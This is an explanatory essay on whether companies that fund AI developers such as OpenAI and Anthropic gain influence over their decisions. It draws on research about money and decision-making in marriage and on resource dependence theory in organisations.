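# Whether Funding an AI Developer Gives a Say in Its Decisions

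## What funders supply to an AI developer, and what it means to have a say

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, largely with other companies' resources. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank have all bought stakes in one or both of them, and several of these firms also rent them chips and data centres. A contribution is anything a party supplies to an organisation, whether money, computing power, chips, customers or labour. Regulators and the public have an interest in knowing whether such contributions let funders direct what the developers do. Family researchers have long studied a similar question about marriage, which is whether the spouse who brings in more money also decides more.

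### Why developers need outside resources

A developer's largest expense is compute, the chips and data-centre capacity it uses to train and run its models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, draws on internal documents from the companies in three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic). In one document, a cloud company wrote that the quality of an AI system now depended mostly on how much computing went into its training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion within two years.

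OpenAI's sales did not cover its spending in 2025, when it took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. These figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, which relied on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts.

Anthropic is closer to covering its costs from revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. The blogger thezvi calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion on hand. So Anthropic needs outside money less for current expenses than for future commitments. Rijo put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, about thirteen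 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Developers have to order capacity years before they know how many customers they will have, and funders carry part of the risk. Amodei has said that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

### What funders supply

The most familiar contribution is a one-time payment for shares, which give the buyer a part of the company's value. Investors committed $122 billion in the round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. Amazon agreed to $50 billion of it, and Nvidia and SoftBank to $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But Amazon owes $35 billion of its commitment only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, so OpenAI may not receive the full amount.

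Loans come in several forms. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. In the middle of 2026, Amazon held $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes. They convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, so their value rises with the share price. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values them at about $152.8 billion at $83 a share, the price Anthropic set in November 2026 when it first offered shares to the public. Anthropic also has an ordinary bank credit line of $15 billion. In other deals, a special-purpose company rather than Anthropic borrows the money, buys chips with it and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*).

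Donations buy neither shares nor a claim on profits. OpenAI started out on them in 2015, as a non-profit.

Cloud capacity is the contribution most often bundled with another. A cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's data centres. FTC staff called this circular spending. According to public reports the staff collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's last $4 billion. The arrangement limits the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

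Chips can come from the cloud company or from a separate supplier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts that Broadcom rents equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which makes it a lender as well as a landlord. Under the contracts, the notes never pay out in cash and carry 9% interest in normal conditions.

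Customers are easy to overlook as funders because their payments aren't recorded as investments. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In its filing, Anthropic called the three firms "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

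### Rights to decide and rights to money

A decision right is an enforceable power to make a decision, block it, be consulted on it, or choose the people who make it. The rights a funder might hold vary widely in reach.

1. Choosing the board. Directors set a company's priorities and can replace its chief executive, so whoever elects and removes the directors has an indirect hold on everything else.
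2. Voting as a shareholder. Shareholders vote on a short list of large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. A holder with few votes may never change a result.
3. A veto. The holder can stop a decision but cannot put another in its place. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, can halt the release of a model, as jeanne-s (2026) explained in a guide to the governance of the two companies.
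4. Consultation. The company has to hear the holder out and may then do as it likes.
5. A board observer's seat. The observer attends meetings and learns a good deal but has no vote. Microsoft had such a seat at OpenAI and gave it up in 2024.
6. Contract terms. A clause settles one subject in advance. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, which closed the question of where OpenAI would rent its computing.

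Ranking rights by how many decisions they affect can give the wrong order for any single subject. A right to be consulted covers many topics but doesn't bind the developer on any of them, so a funder can have more control through an exclusivity clause, which is fully binding on the one topic it covers. FTC staff found at least one partnership whose terms effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and the partner didn't need a vote or board seat for this. They also found that the cloud companies had used their consultation and similar rights to varying degrees, so a list of contractual rights gives only a rough idea of how often they were used.

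A cash-flow right is a claim on a company's profits or on the proceeds of its sale, and it may come with no decision rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares. An investor pays $3 billion for 30 non-voting shares, employees own another 50 non-voting shares, and the founders own 20 voting shares. If the company pays out $1 billion in profits, the investor receives $300 million and the founders $200 million. If shareholders vote on a merger, only the founders' 20 shares count. Anyone with 11 of those shares can decide the vote while holding 11% of the company's value, even if the investor with 30% objects.

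Anthropic's share structure separates economic rights from voting rights. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, have the same claim on value as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but no votes except where the law requires them. Class T stock has no economic rights but lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees with no financial stake, elect a majority of the board.

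### Formal and real authority

Someone can have the right to make a decision while someone else makes it. Economists' standard terms for this come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what the organisation does, whoever holds the right. In the paper's stock example, a company's shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

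In their model the gap comes from information. A principal (a board, say) has formal authority over an agent (the management), and the agent looks for a project to propose. With probability E the principal learns enough to judge the projects, and she then imposes her favourite. If she learns nothing, choosing blindly could be disastrous, so she approves what the agent recommends, provided he has found something out, which happens with probability e. Her expected payoff is

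E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is her profit from her own favourite project, α is the fraction of B that she gets on average from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The principal then makes the choice 20% of the time. The agent gets his way in 72% of cases, although he has no right to decide anything, and in the remaining 8% nothing happens because neither side knows enough.

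This could apply to funders, since few of them can follow a developer's research in detail. Aghion and Tirole add that overload shifts real authority downwards, and so does having several owners, because each gets only part of the benefit of stepping in. A funder with no formal authority is weaker still, because the developer will follow its recommendations only when that suits the developer. But their basic model covers a single project with no later round of funding, so it leaves out the possibility that a funder gains real authority by declining to pay the next time, whatever its shares entitle it to.

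### A test of influence

Neither money nor rights alone settle whether a funder has a say, so a test has to be based on the developer's decisions. A funder has a say in a decision when the developer would otherwise have decided differently.

A funder has a say in a decision when the developer decides differently than it would have if the same contribution had come from someone who did not care about the decision. Comparing with a developer that received nothing is less useful, because every contribution changes what a developer does in a trivial sense. Without compute, for example, it could not train a large model at all. When a developer spends a funder's $5 billion on chips, the funder has enabled the purchase. The funder has also had a say if the developer bought the chips from it but would have preferred another supplier.

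Nobody can observe that second developer, so it is possible to overestimate or underestimate the funder's say. Shared interests can look like control, because a funder usually picks a developer whose plans it already likes and is then pleased by decisions the developer would have made anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's gain from becoming informed is B·(1 − e·α), where B is its benefit from its preferred project, e is the probability that the agent is informed, and α is how closely their interests align. With e at 0.9, the gain is 0.73·B when α is 0.3 but only 0.19·B when α is 0.9. The more the two sides agree, the less reason the funder has to pay attention, so a funder that is hardly watching may get nearly everything it wants.

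A funder's influence is easy to miss when it leaves no trace. A developer that expects an objection may drop a plan before anyone objects, so there is no vote, letter or veto to find. An unused right is therefore poor evidence of how much influence its holder has, because the holder may never have disagreed or the developer may have avoided proposing anything the holder would block.

The test can be hard to apply to cloud contracts even with documents in hand. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud deal. But FTC staff found papers suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. That is decent evidence of what the investors wanted, but it does not show that the developers wanted something else. The developers also received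 discounts, some much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, and might have chosen the same cloud anyway. The rule about launching on the partner's cloud is a clearer case, because it is difficult to see why a developer would restrict itself that way unless somebody asked, though the funder still paid for the concession.

The best evidence that funders have a say comes from open disagreements, where both sides' wishes are on record before the decision. The developer's statements also help, though it may have its own reasons for making them. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors at that scale of funding needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It gave this as one reason for a planned reorganisation. This suggests that funders required the change, but managers who already wanted a more ordinary company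 could have written the same sentence.

### Which decisions

How much say a funder has may also depend on the decision. Four kinds matter most for AI developers: who leads the company, which models it releases and with what safety precautions, where it buys its compute, and how it is structured, including who elects the board and how much investors can earn. A cloud company has an obvious commercial interest in where its partner buys compute and perhaps only a mild one in how the partner tests a model, so it could have a great deal of say over the purchase and none over the testing. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for stepping in only on matters important to them, and a funder might well behave the same way. Evidence about one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence about the others.

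There are four main views about what gives a party a say in decisions. According to resource theory, which comes from research on marriage, a party's say grows with its contribution. Other family researchers think that norms about who ought to decide matter more than who brings in the money. Resource dependence theory, from the study of organisations, predicts that a developer will yield to whoever controls something it needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The fourth view, common among lawyers and economists, is that a funder has the say specified in its shares and contracts, however much it has paid.

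## Two views from research on couples: earnings decide, or norms do

Resource theory began with a survey of wives in and around Detroit, which Robert Blood and Donald Wolfe published in 1960 as *Husbands and Wives*. One of their questions was why some husbands had the final word at home and others did not. According to Merrill's (1961) review of the book, they found that husbands had no more authority than others in the groups thought to keep to the old rule that the husband decides: farmers, Catholics, older couples, immigrants from rural Europe and people with little schooling. Blood and Wolfe therefore rejected the common explanation, tradition, and attributed the differences to what each spouse brought to the marriage.

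### The case for earnings

The survey covered 909 wives, 731 of them in the city and 178 on farms in nearby counties. Each wife said who usually made the final decision about eight matters, which Hacker (1977), in *Problems in Defining and Measuring Marital Power Cross-Culturally*, listed:

- what job the husband should take
- what car to get
- whether to buy life insurance
- where to go on holiday
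- what house or apartment to take
- whether the wife should have a job
- which doctor to call when a member of the family falls ill
- how much the family can afford to spend on food each week

Blood and Wolfe scored each answer from one point if the wife always decided to five if the husband always did, with three if they decided equally. They added up the points, giving every decision the same weight. If a husband always chose the car and his wife always chose the doctor, the two answers cancelled out.

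A husband's score tended to rise with his occupational status, income and schooling. Wives with jobs had more say than wives without them, and the more years a wife had worked since the wedding, the more say she had. The spouses' relative education mattered too. In the scores Benson reports in *Marital Power*, a 1976 dissertation on this research, wives had the most say when they had more education than their husbands and the husbands held the better manual jobs, and the least when they had less education and the husbands held the higher white-collar jobs.

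Blood and Wolfe concluded that a spouse's say in decisions comes from resources, meaning anything one partner can offer to help the other satisfy needs or reach goals. Benson found two separate mechanisms in their account. The first is competence, where a spouse who succeeds at work gains skills and knowledge about matters like taxes and insurance, and the other spouse defers to that knowledge. The second is gratitude, where a wife who benefits from her husband's income and standing may willingly let him decide. Blood and Wolfe barely discussed threats, mentioning only once that a spouse might gain power by withholding resources.

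The theory applies equally to men and women, so it predicts that a wife who earns more than her husband will have more say than he does, for the same reasons that a higher-earning husband usually has more say.

But the Detroit survey is weaker support than it looks. Blood and Wolfe developed the theory afterwards to explain results they had not expected, so those results can't be used to test it. Some of the figures also don't fit the theory. For example, husbands in the better manual jobs had less say than husbands in the worse ones. And one of the eight decisions in the survey was whether the wife should work, so part of an employed wife's higher score may reflect that she had decided to take a job.

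Wives with preschool children are harder for the theory to explain, because they had the least say of all while putting a great deal of work into the home. Blood and Wolfe argued that resources from outside the home count for more, and that small children keep a wife from acquiring them. But they did not explain why childcare, which meets the husband's needs as well, should count for less than a wage. If they were right, the theory is about money and status, and contributing labour gives a spouse much less say.

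Hacker also reported an objection from another sociologist, Gillespie, who argued that husbands and wives never started as equals, because society gave men better access to education and well-paid work. This objection is consistent with the claim that resources give spouses a say, but it makes it misleading to describe husbands as having earned their authority in a fair competition.

### The same resources in other countries

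Researchers repeated the survey in France, Greece and Yugoslavia, adapting the list of decisions to each country. Benson compared the results and found these main patterns.

| | Detroit area | Paris and Bordeaux | Athens | A Serbian city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wives in the sample | 909 | 550 | 133 | 117 |
| Do employed wives have more say? | Yes | Yes | Only on matters traditionally left to women | Yes |
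| Husband's say as his education rises | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Husband's say as his income rises | Rises | Rises | Falls, then rises | Highest at low incomes |

A job gave wives more say in all four places, which is good evidence for resource theory. In France, wives who earned the same as their husbands had about as much say as wives who earned less, and only wives who earned more than their husbands had significantly more.

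The theory failed for Greek and Yugoslav husbands, who had less say the more education they had. Constantina Safilios-Rothschild, who ran the Athens survey, suggested that educated men had encountered more liberal ideas about marriage. The Yugoslav researchers found some support for this, since husbands with little schooling more often held traditional views of the family. Education may therefore have given a husband more to offer while making him less inclined to insist on his authority.

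In 1967 the American sociologist Hyman Rodman tried to build these differences into the theory. He argued that the effect of a resource depends on what the culture expects of husbands and wives. A larger income changes little where nearly everyone agrees on who should decide, whether that is the husband or both spouses together. It matters most where people have not settled the question, as he thought was true in the United States.

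Rodman's version fits the four countries better, but it is harder to refute. Unless researchers measure culture separately, they can explain almost any result by supposing a suitable one. The Athenian and Serbian samples were also small, and the Serbian one came from a single car factory. Benson thought that this line of research had reached an impasse by 1976, with each new study adding to the contradictions.

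### The case for norms

Other researchers doubted that money works the same way for women as for men. Candace West and Don Zimmerman proposed in 1987 that gender is something people do, by trying to show others and themselves that they are properly masculine or feminine for the situation. In marriage, the husband is conventionally expected to provide and the wife to look after the home.

A couple in which the wife earns more departs from the expectation that the husband will be the main earner, and the spouses may try to make up for it in other ways. Sociologists call this gender display. Resource theory implies that a wife's say keeps rising with her share of the income. If gender display matters, her say should rise only up to a point, and the husband should regain some of his say when she earns nearly everything.

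The early evidence came from housework. Brines in 1994, Greenstein in 2000 and Bittman and colleagues in 2003 all found signs that couples compensated when the wife out-earned her husband, with him avoiding housework and her taking on more of it. A simple exchange of money for domestic work would lead to the opposite. But housework is not the same as decision-making, and a husband who avoided it could still have no influence over decisions such as the mortgage.

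Tichenor (2005), in *Maintaining Men's Dominance*, studied couples' decisions directly. She interviewed the husbands and wives of 30 couples separately, for one to four hours each. In 22 of the couples, the wife earned at least 50% more than her husband or worked in a clearly higher-status job. These wives made $47,000 a year on average and their husbands $22,000. In the other eight couples, the spouses were roughly equal or the husband was ahead. All the wives worked full-time, so Tichenor could separate the effect of having a job from that of out-earning a husband.

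Tichenor found that their higher earnings gave the wives very little extra say. Jill, a bank manager, disliked a convertible her husband wanted to buy and was sure he would have given it up if she had objected. She kept quiet because she feared people would accuse her of controlling him. "I could have more influence if I exercised it," she told Tichenor. Bonnie, a corporate lawyer, made $114,000 while her husband made $3,000. The couple took care to treat the money as joint, but she thought she would feel entitled to less say if he were the one earning it.

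When the wife earned most of the money, the couples also broadened what counted as providing, describing the husband as a provider because he managed the finances or looked after the children. Tichenor doubted that anyone would call a stay-at-home wife a provider for doing the same things. She argued that husbands who were still seen as providers found it easier to keep the privileges that went with that role.

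These interviews show how a norm could cancel the effect of money, but not how often it does. Tichenor recruited mostly through an advertisement in a local newspaper, and her volunteers were largely white and well educated. Only six of the 22 couples had known when they married that the wife would earn more, so many may have seen the situation as temporary. Some husbands in the comparison group also made purchases without asking their wives, so the interviews are better evidence that extra earnings failed to raise a wife's say than that they lowered it.

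Resource theory can explain some of this. Blumberg and Coleman, whose work Tichenor drew on, suggested in 1989 that social expectations discount a wife's income, so that each dollar she earns brings less say than a dollar her husband earns. Her say would still rise with her income, only more slowly, so a discount would not explain a wife losing say as she earns more.

### A survey of 27 European countries

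Klesment and Van Bavel (2022), in *Women's relative resources and couples' gender balance in financial decision-making*, used a 2010 European Union survey of 72,638 couples in 27 countries, which was large enough to look for a reversal. Each partner could answer "more likely me", "balanced" or "more likely my partner" to questions about who decided on expensive furniture and appliances, borrowing money and using savings. A separate question covered who generally had the final say on important decisions.

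The researchers scored each of the three financial answers as −1 if the woman decided, +1 if the man did and 0 if the decision was balanced, then added the scores. A negative total made the woman the main decider, and a positive total the man. By this measure, 76% of couples had balanced financial decisions, the woman was the main decider in 9% and the man in 10%. The remaining couples gave too few answers to score.

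The 76% probably overstates how much couples share decision-making. The survey's guidelines told people to answer "balanced" if the other partner sometimes made the decision. The scoring also adds to the overstatement. If a woman always chooses the furniture, her husband always decides about loans, and they discuss their savings, their total is zero, so they count as balanced even though they decide only one of the three matters together.

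Klesment and Van Bavel then compared couples by the woman's share of their joint earnings, holding constant factors such as total income, education, age, children and the husband's months of unemployment. When she earned more than half, the chance that she was the main financial decider rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points from below 10%, a large proportional increase that affects few couples. Most couples answered "balanced" whoever earned more.

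The next table gives the full pattern in terms of odds, meaning the number of couples in which one partner is the main decider for every couple that decides jointly. Each figure is the ratio of those odds to the odds in couples where the woman earns 26–50% of the income. In the top row, for example, the odds that the man decides on finances are 1.79 times as high as in those couples.

| Woman's share of earnings | Finances: she decides | Finances: he decides | General: she decides | General: he decides |
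|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1.11 | 1.79 | 0.94 | 1.36 |
| 11–25% | 1.03 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 26–50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51–75% | 1.33 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| 76–90% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.78 |
| 91–100% | 1.60 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

These results fit resource theory fairly well. The man's odds of deciding on finances fall steadily until the woman earns 75% of the income, and hers rise when she begins to out-earn him. Below half, her share of the income barely affects her own odds, as in the French survey. Earning nearly all the income also helps both sexes by a similar amount, with odds of 1.79 for men and 1.60 for women.

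The reversal appears in the bottom row. Men whose partners earn more than 90% of the income are more likely to be the main financial decider than men whose partners earn 51–75%. Gender display implies this, and resource theory can't easily explain it. But the effect is modest, since these men are only about as likely to be the main decider as men in couples with similar earnings, and much less likely than male breadwinners. The small drop in the woman's own odds is not statistically significant, so her partner's gain comes largely from fewer joint decisions. On general decisions, neither change is statistically significant. Klesment and Van Bavel suggested that couples are more prone to gender display over major spending because it was traditionally the man's business.

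The reversal may have causes other than gender display. The survey counted only income from work, so a husband who owned property or had large savings could look dependent when he wasn't. A man without a job may also have more time to compare loans. Both explanations fit resource theory if time and wealth count as resources.

### Whether earnings are the cause

Couples choose each other, which weakens all of these surveys. A man who likes to share decisions may be more willing to marry a woman with a good career. She would then have both a high income and a lot of say, even if neither caused the other. More say at home could also raise a wife's income, because she may find it easier to insist on keeping her job.

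Klesment and Van Bavel acknowledged that they could not rule out selection. Their results on education ease this concern a little. Women with more education than their partners were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be the main financial decider than women with the same education, after allowing for earnings, and women with less education were 2.3 points less likely. Most people finish their schooling before they settle down, so having a say at home is unlikely to have affected their education. Selection remains possible, though, because a woman who marries a less educated man may have chosen him partly for his attitudes.

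Experiments avoid much of this difficulty because someone outside the couple decides who gets the money. Klesment and Van Bavel cite two such studies, by Nobles and McKelvey in 2015 and Urbina in 2020. Urbina studied conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families that meet certain requirements. Together, the two studies found that extra cash affected women's part in household decisions, their autonomy and whether one spouse migrated. This is the best evidence that resources themselves matter. But when a government pays wives, families may also come to see the wife as the right person to manage the money, so norms could add to the effect of the cash.

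Gupta raised a different objection in 2007, to the evidence for gender display in housework. He argued that a wife's own earnings might matter more than her share of the couple's income. Wives who earn nearly all of the couple's income often have low wages and live in poor households. They may do a lot of housework because they can't afford to pay for cleaning or ready meals. A researcher who looked only at income shares could mistake this for an attempt to appear feminine.

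The objection has less force against the European reversal. Suppose two couples each earn €40,000, with the woman earning €24,000 in one and €38,000 in the other. The second woman has both the larger share and the larger income. If her own income gave her more say, her husband should have less say than the first woman's husband, but he is estimated to have more. Klesment and Van Bavel compared couples at similar levels of joint income in this way. Their model assumed that a given share has the same effect in rich and poor couples, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection.

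Norms could also be a consequence of how a couple makes decisions. Luo and Kan (2025), in *The Interplay of Economic Resources, Family Decision Power, and Gender Ideology*, used 2014 survey data on 3,300 employed wives in China. Their outcome was the wives' attitudes about gender rather than their power, measured by how strongly each wife agreed that men should focus on their careers and women on the family. They also recorded whether she was responsible for at least one of four kinds of decision (household spending, savings and investments, buying a house, and buying other expensive goods), and 46% were.

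Luo and Kan were most interested in wives whose decision-making power did not match their financial position. They use "penalty" for a wife who depends relatively little on her husband's income but has no decision-making power, and "bonus" for a wife who depends on it heavily but has such power. Penalty wives' attitudes were about 0.12 standard deviations more traditional than those of equally independent wives with power, and bonus wives' attitudes were about 0.05 standard deviations more traditional than those of other dependent wives. Luo and Kan suggest that penalty wives adjust their beliefs to fit their situation, and that bonus wives accept dependence because they get authority in return.

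These differences are small, and Luo and Kan do not claim causation. Their independent group also includes any wife who earned more than about 35% of the couple's income, so a penalty wife may well have earned less than her husband. Still, if they are right about the mechanism, a wife's traditional beliefs are weak evidence that norms deprived her of a say, because she may have adopted those beliefs after finding that she had no say.

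### Carrying out decisions and settling who decides

Most of this research relies on asking people who decides, and their answers may not describe power. Blood and Wolfe questioned only wives, which led Safilios-Rothschild to call such work "wives' family sociology". The European survey that Klesment and Van Bavel used interviewed both partners, and the men's answers produced the same basic patterns as the women's. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, since Tichenor's couples often agreed on a flattering description of the husband's role.

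Even an accurate answer can mislead. If a husband makes the final decision about a holiday but picks the place his wife wanted, Blood and Wolfe still credit him with the power. Benson tried to improve on this measure in her study of 90 newlywed couples in Michigan. Shortly after the wedding, she asked them how they wanted to divide household tasks, and several months later she asked how they had actually divided them. She then measured each spouse's power by how far they had got what they originally wanted, using only the tasks on which they had disagreed.

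This is similar to testing a funder's say by looking at open disagreements. Her results were mixed, but one shows why counting wins can mislead. Husbands gave way to wives they considered dependable, but only on matters the husbands thought unimportant, while wives gave way to dependable husbands on important matters too.

Safilios-Rothschild made a more basic criticism in 1970, that making a decision is different from settling who will make it. A husband who finds grocery shopping tedious may leave it to his wife. She then makes hundreds of decisions a year, and a survey would record her as having a great deal of say, but she has it because he didn't want the job. In the European survey, women were the main deciders about everyday shopping in just over half of couples, and men in about 5%. These figures can't distinguish a woman who has authority over the budget from one whose partner has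 handed her a chore.

One of Tichenor's couples illustrates the distinction. Sam told his wife Monica that she could buy either a Toyota Camry or a Honda, although the car was for her and she earned 50% more than he did. Monica could choose the car, but only from the options Sam had set. A researcher who asked only who had picked it might well have recorded the decision as Monica's.

The difference is easiest to see when the partner who usually makes a decision makes one the other dislikes. Cindy, another of the wives, planned to buy her children new school clothes on credit. Her husband Don said they could not afford it and lost his temper. She told him she earned more than he did and would spend money if she wanted to, which made him angrier. Cindy described it as one of their worst fights and had not made the same argument since. She may have bought the clothes in most years without discussion,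 but Don evidently believed he could overrule her.

Tichenor relied on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued in 1974 that power can operate without open conflict. If a wife asks her husband to do more housework and he refuses, he uses his power openly. If she stops asking because she expects another argument, he benefits from the earlier refusal without having to repeat it. If she never asks because she believes housework is a wife's duty, he benefits from a norm that neither of them has questioned. Researchers who study only disagreements will miss the last two situations. But a wife who never objects may be content with the arrangement, and Lukes's approach gives researchers no simple way to tell whether she is.

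### What carries over to organisations

A wife who earns 60% of a couple's income doesn't get 60% of the votes on whether to move house, so her earnings can only influence decisions informally. This makes marriage useful for studying what a contribution does when it comes with no decision rights. If organisations worked the same way, a large funder with no rights would have somewhat more say than a small one, most of that increase would come once it supplied more than everyone else combined, and many decisions would not change. The comparison is loose, because a couple has two contributors and a company may have dozens.

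The distinction between making decisions and choosing who makes them applies well to companies, and more easily than to marriages. Researchers have to infer which spouse could overrule the other, but they can read in a company's charter who elects the directors. A funder that takes part in many routine decisions may therefore have less power than one that takes part in none but can replace the people who make them.

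Organisations also have norms about who should decide, but these concern roles, not gender. A bank can lend a company as much money as its largest shareholder has invested, and a big customer can provide more than either. Few people would expect the bank or the customer to choose the chief executive, and both might hesitate to ask. Such a norm would reduce the influence that money brings, much as Blumberg and Coleman thought social expectations reduce the influence a wife gains from her wage.

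Gender display has no close counterpart in the relationship between an AI developer and its funder. The wives in Tichenor's study gave up control over decisions so that their marriages would look conventional. A company that depends on one backer may also want to look independent, and the backer may help by playing down its influence, but neither has to give up any control to do that. Their public statements about independence are therefore poor evidence of whether the backer has a say.

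Love is another difference between a marriage and a funding relationship. People expect spouses to consider each other's wishes, as Benson pointed out, so a wife who gives way may want her husband to be happy. Companies have less reason to make sacrifices for their investors, so pressure from the funder is a more likely explanation when a developer gives up something it wanted.

The timing also differs, since a wage arrives every month and can stop, while an investor often pays once and the company spends the money. Resource theory measures how much each party contributes, with little attention to how easily the other could manage without it. Two funders that have each paid $5 billion count the same, even if the developer could replace one within a week and the other not at all.

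## The view that power follows dependence

Sociologists who study dependence focus less on how much a funder has paid than on how well the developer could manage without that funder. Much of their work goes back to *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), which treats power as a property of relationships rather than of people or groups. A firm may dominate one partner and give way to another, so calling it powerful means little without saying over whom.

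### Wanting something and being able to get it elsewhere

Emerson considered two parties, A and B, which can be people or groups. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he equated it with B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can provide or withhold. It falls with how easily B could get the same thing elsewhere, allowing for what B would give up by switching. He left the exact formula open, as a question for experiments.

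One of his examples is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if he could easily borrow elsewhere. The size of the loan is not a separate factor in the theory. A bank that lends $1 million in a town with twenty other willing banks may have less power over the builder than one that lends $100,000 where no other bank will.

Dependence usually runs both ways. The bank, for example, also wants the interest. If each side depends equally on the other, neither has an advantage, but Emerson thought each may still control a good deal of what the other does.

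Nobody can observe A's power until A demands something that B would rather not do. That power can also extend beyond the matter in which B depends on A. Emerson noted that one person might exploit another's need for love and respect to draw them into crime. By the same reasoning, a cloud company could use a developer's need for chips to influence which models the developer releases.

But he also thought that group norms limit this power. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors support the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean ordered him to polish the dean's car. A cloud company that tried to dictate a developer's safety tests might meet similar opposition from the developer's staff and customers, as long as most people regard the tests as the developer's business.

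An unequal relationship tends to be unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker one then looks for a way out. Emerson derived four ways to restore the balance from his definition of dependence:

1. B wants the thing less. A developer could train smaller models and need fewer chips.
2. B finds other sources. The developer could rent from a rival cloud company.
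3. A comes to want more from B. Groups do this when they give status to a valued member who might leave, and a developer could do it by bringing its cloud provider customers or prestige.
4. A loses its alternatives. Weaker parties can achieve this by acting together, as workers do in a union. Developers could bargain jointly for chips, though competition law might stop them.

The weaker party can also change its values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction. Luo and Kan suggested that wives similarly adjust their beliefs to having no say. Managers who at first yielded to a funder could come to agree with it, though the imbalance of power would remain.

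He reported two small-group experiments that supported parts of the theory. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about belonging to it, and less when other groups would accept them.

The sociologist Willard Waller had proposed a simpler version in his 1938 book on the family. According to his principle of least interest, the person who cares least about continuing a relationship has the most power over it. In 2006, Susan Sprecher, Maria Schmeeckle and Diane Felmlee surveyed 101 dating couples and found that partners who thought they were more emotionally involved also thought they had less power. The survey recorded people's own impressions, and feeling powerless may make someone more anxious about the relationship and therefore more involved in it.

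A company that has put a tenth of its value into one developer has more to lose from a quarrel than a company with a small stake. By Waller's principle, its larger contribution may give it less power if it cares more about continuing the relationship than the developer does.

### When organisations give in

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, extended the theory to companies, universities and public bodies, and it became known as resource dependence theory. According to *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013), its main claim is that organisations that control resources vital to a firm's operation have power over the firm and may constrain what it does. How much power they have depends on three features of the resource.

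The first is importance, which depends on how large a share of the organisation's inputs or sales the exchange accounts for and on whether the organisation could carry on without it. Most offices would have to close without electricity, even though it is a small part of their costs. Compute is important to an AI developer in both ways.

Discretion is control over who gets the resource and how they use it. Ownership is the obvious source of discretion, but there are others. A secretary controls access to the boss, and workers can slow down a production line they don't own. Governments can make rules about a resource, so a government that restricts chip sales may have power over developers it has never supplied with anything.

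Concentration means that few suppliers control the resource, so the organisation cannot easily replace one with another. This is closest to Emerson's point about availability.

Pfeffer and Salancik also set out ten conditions under which an organisation gives in to an outsider's demands. For a developer and its funder, they come to this:

1. The developer knows what the funder wants.
2. It gets some resources from the funder.
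3. Those resources are critical or important to its work.
4. The funder controls them, and the developer has no other source.
5. The developer does not control anything critical to the funder.
6. The funder can see what the developer does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Complying does not conflict with the demands of others on whom the developer depends.
8. The developer does not shape the funder's demands.
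9. The developer is able to do what the funder asks.
10. The developer wants to survive.

A funder could fail to meet any of these conditions however much it has paid. A cloud company can easily check where a developer rents its servers but would struggle to judge whether the developer's safety tests were thorough, so condition 6 suggests that the company will have more say over the servers. Condition 7 helps a developer with several funders, because the developer can tell each of them that the others object. Condition 5 fails when the funder has built its own products on the developer's models.

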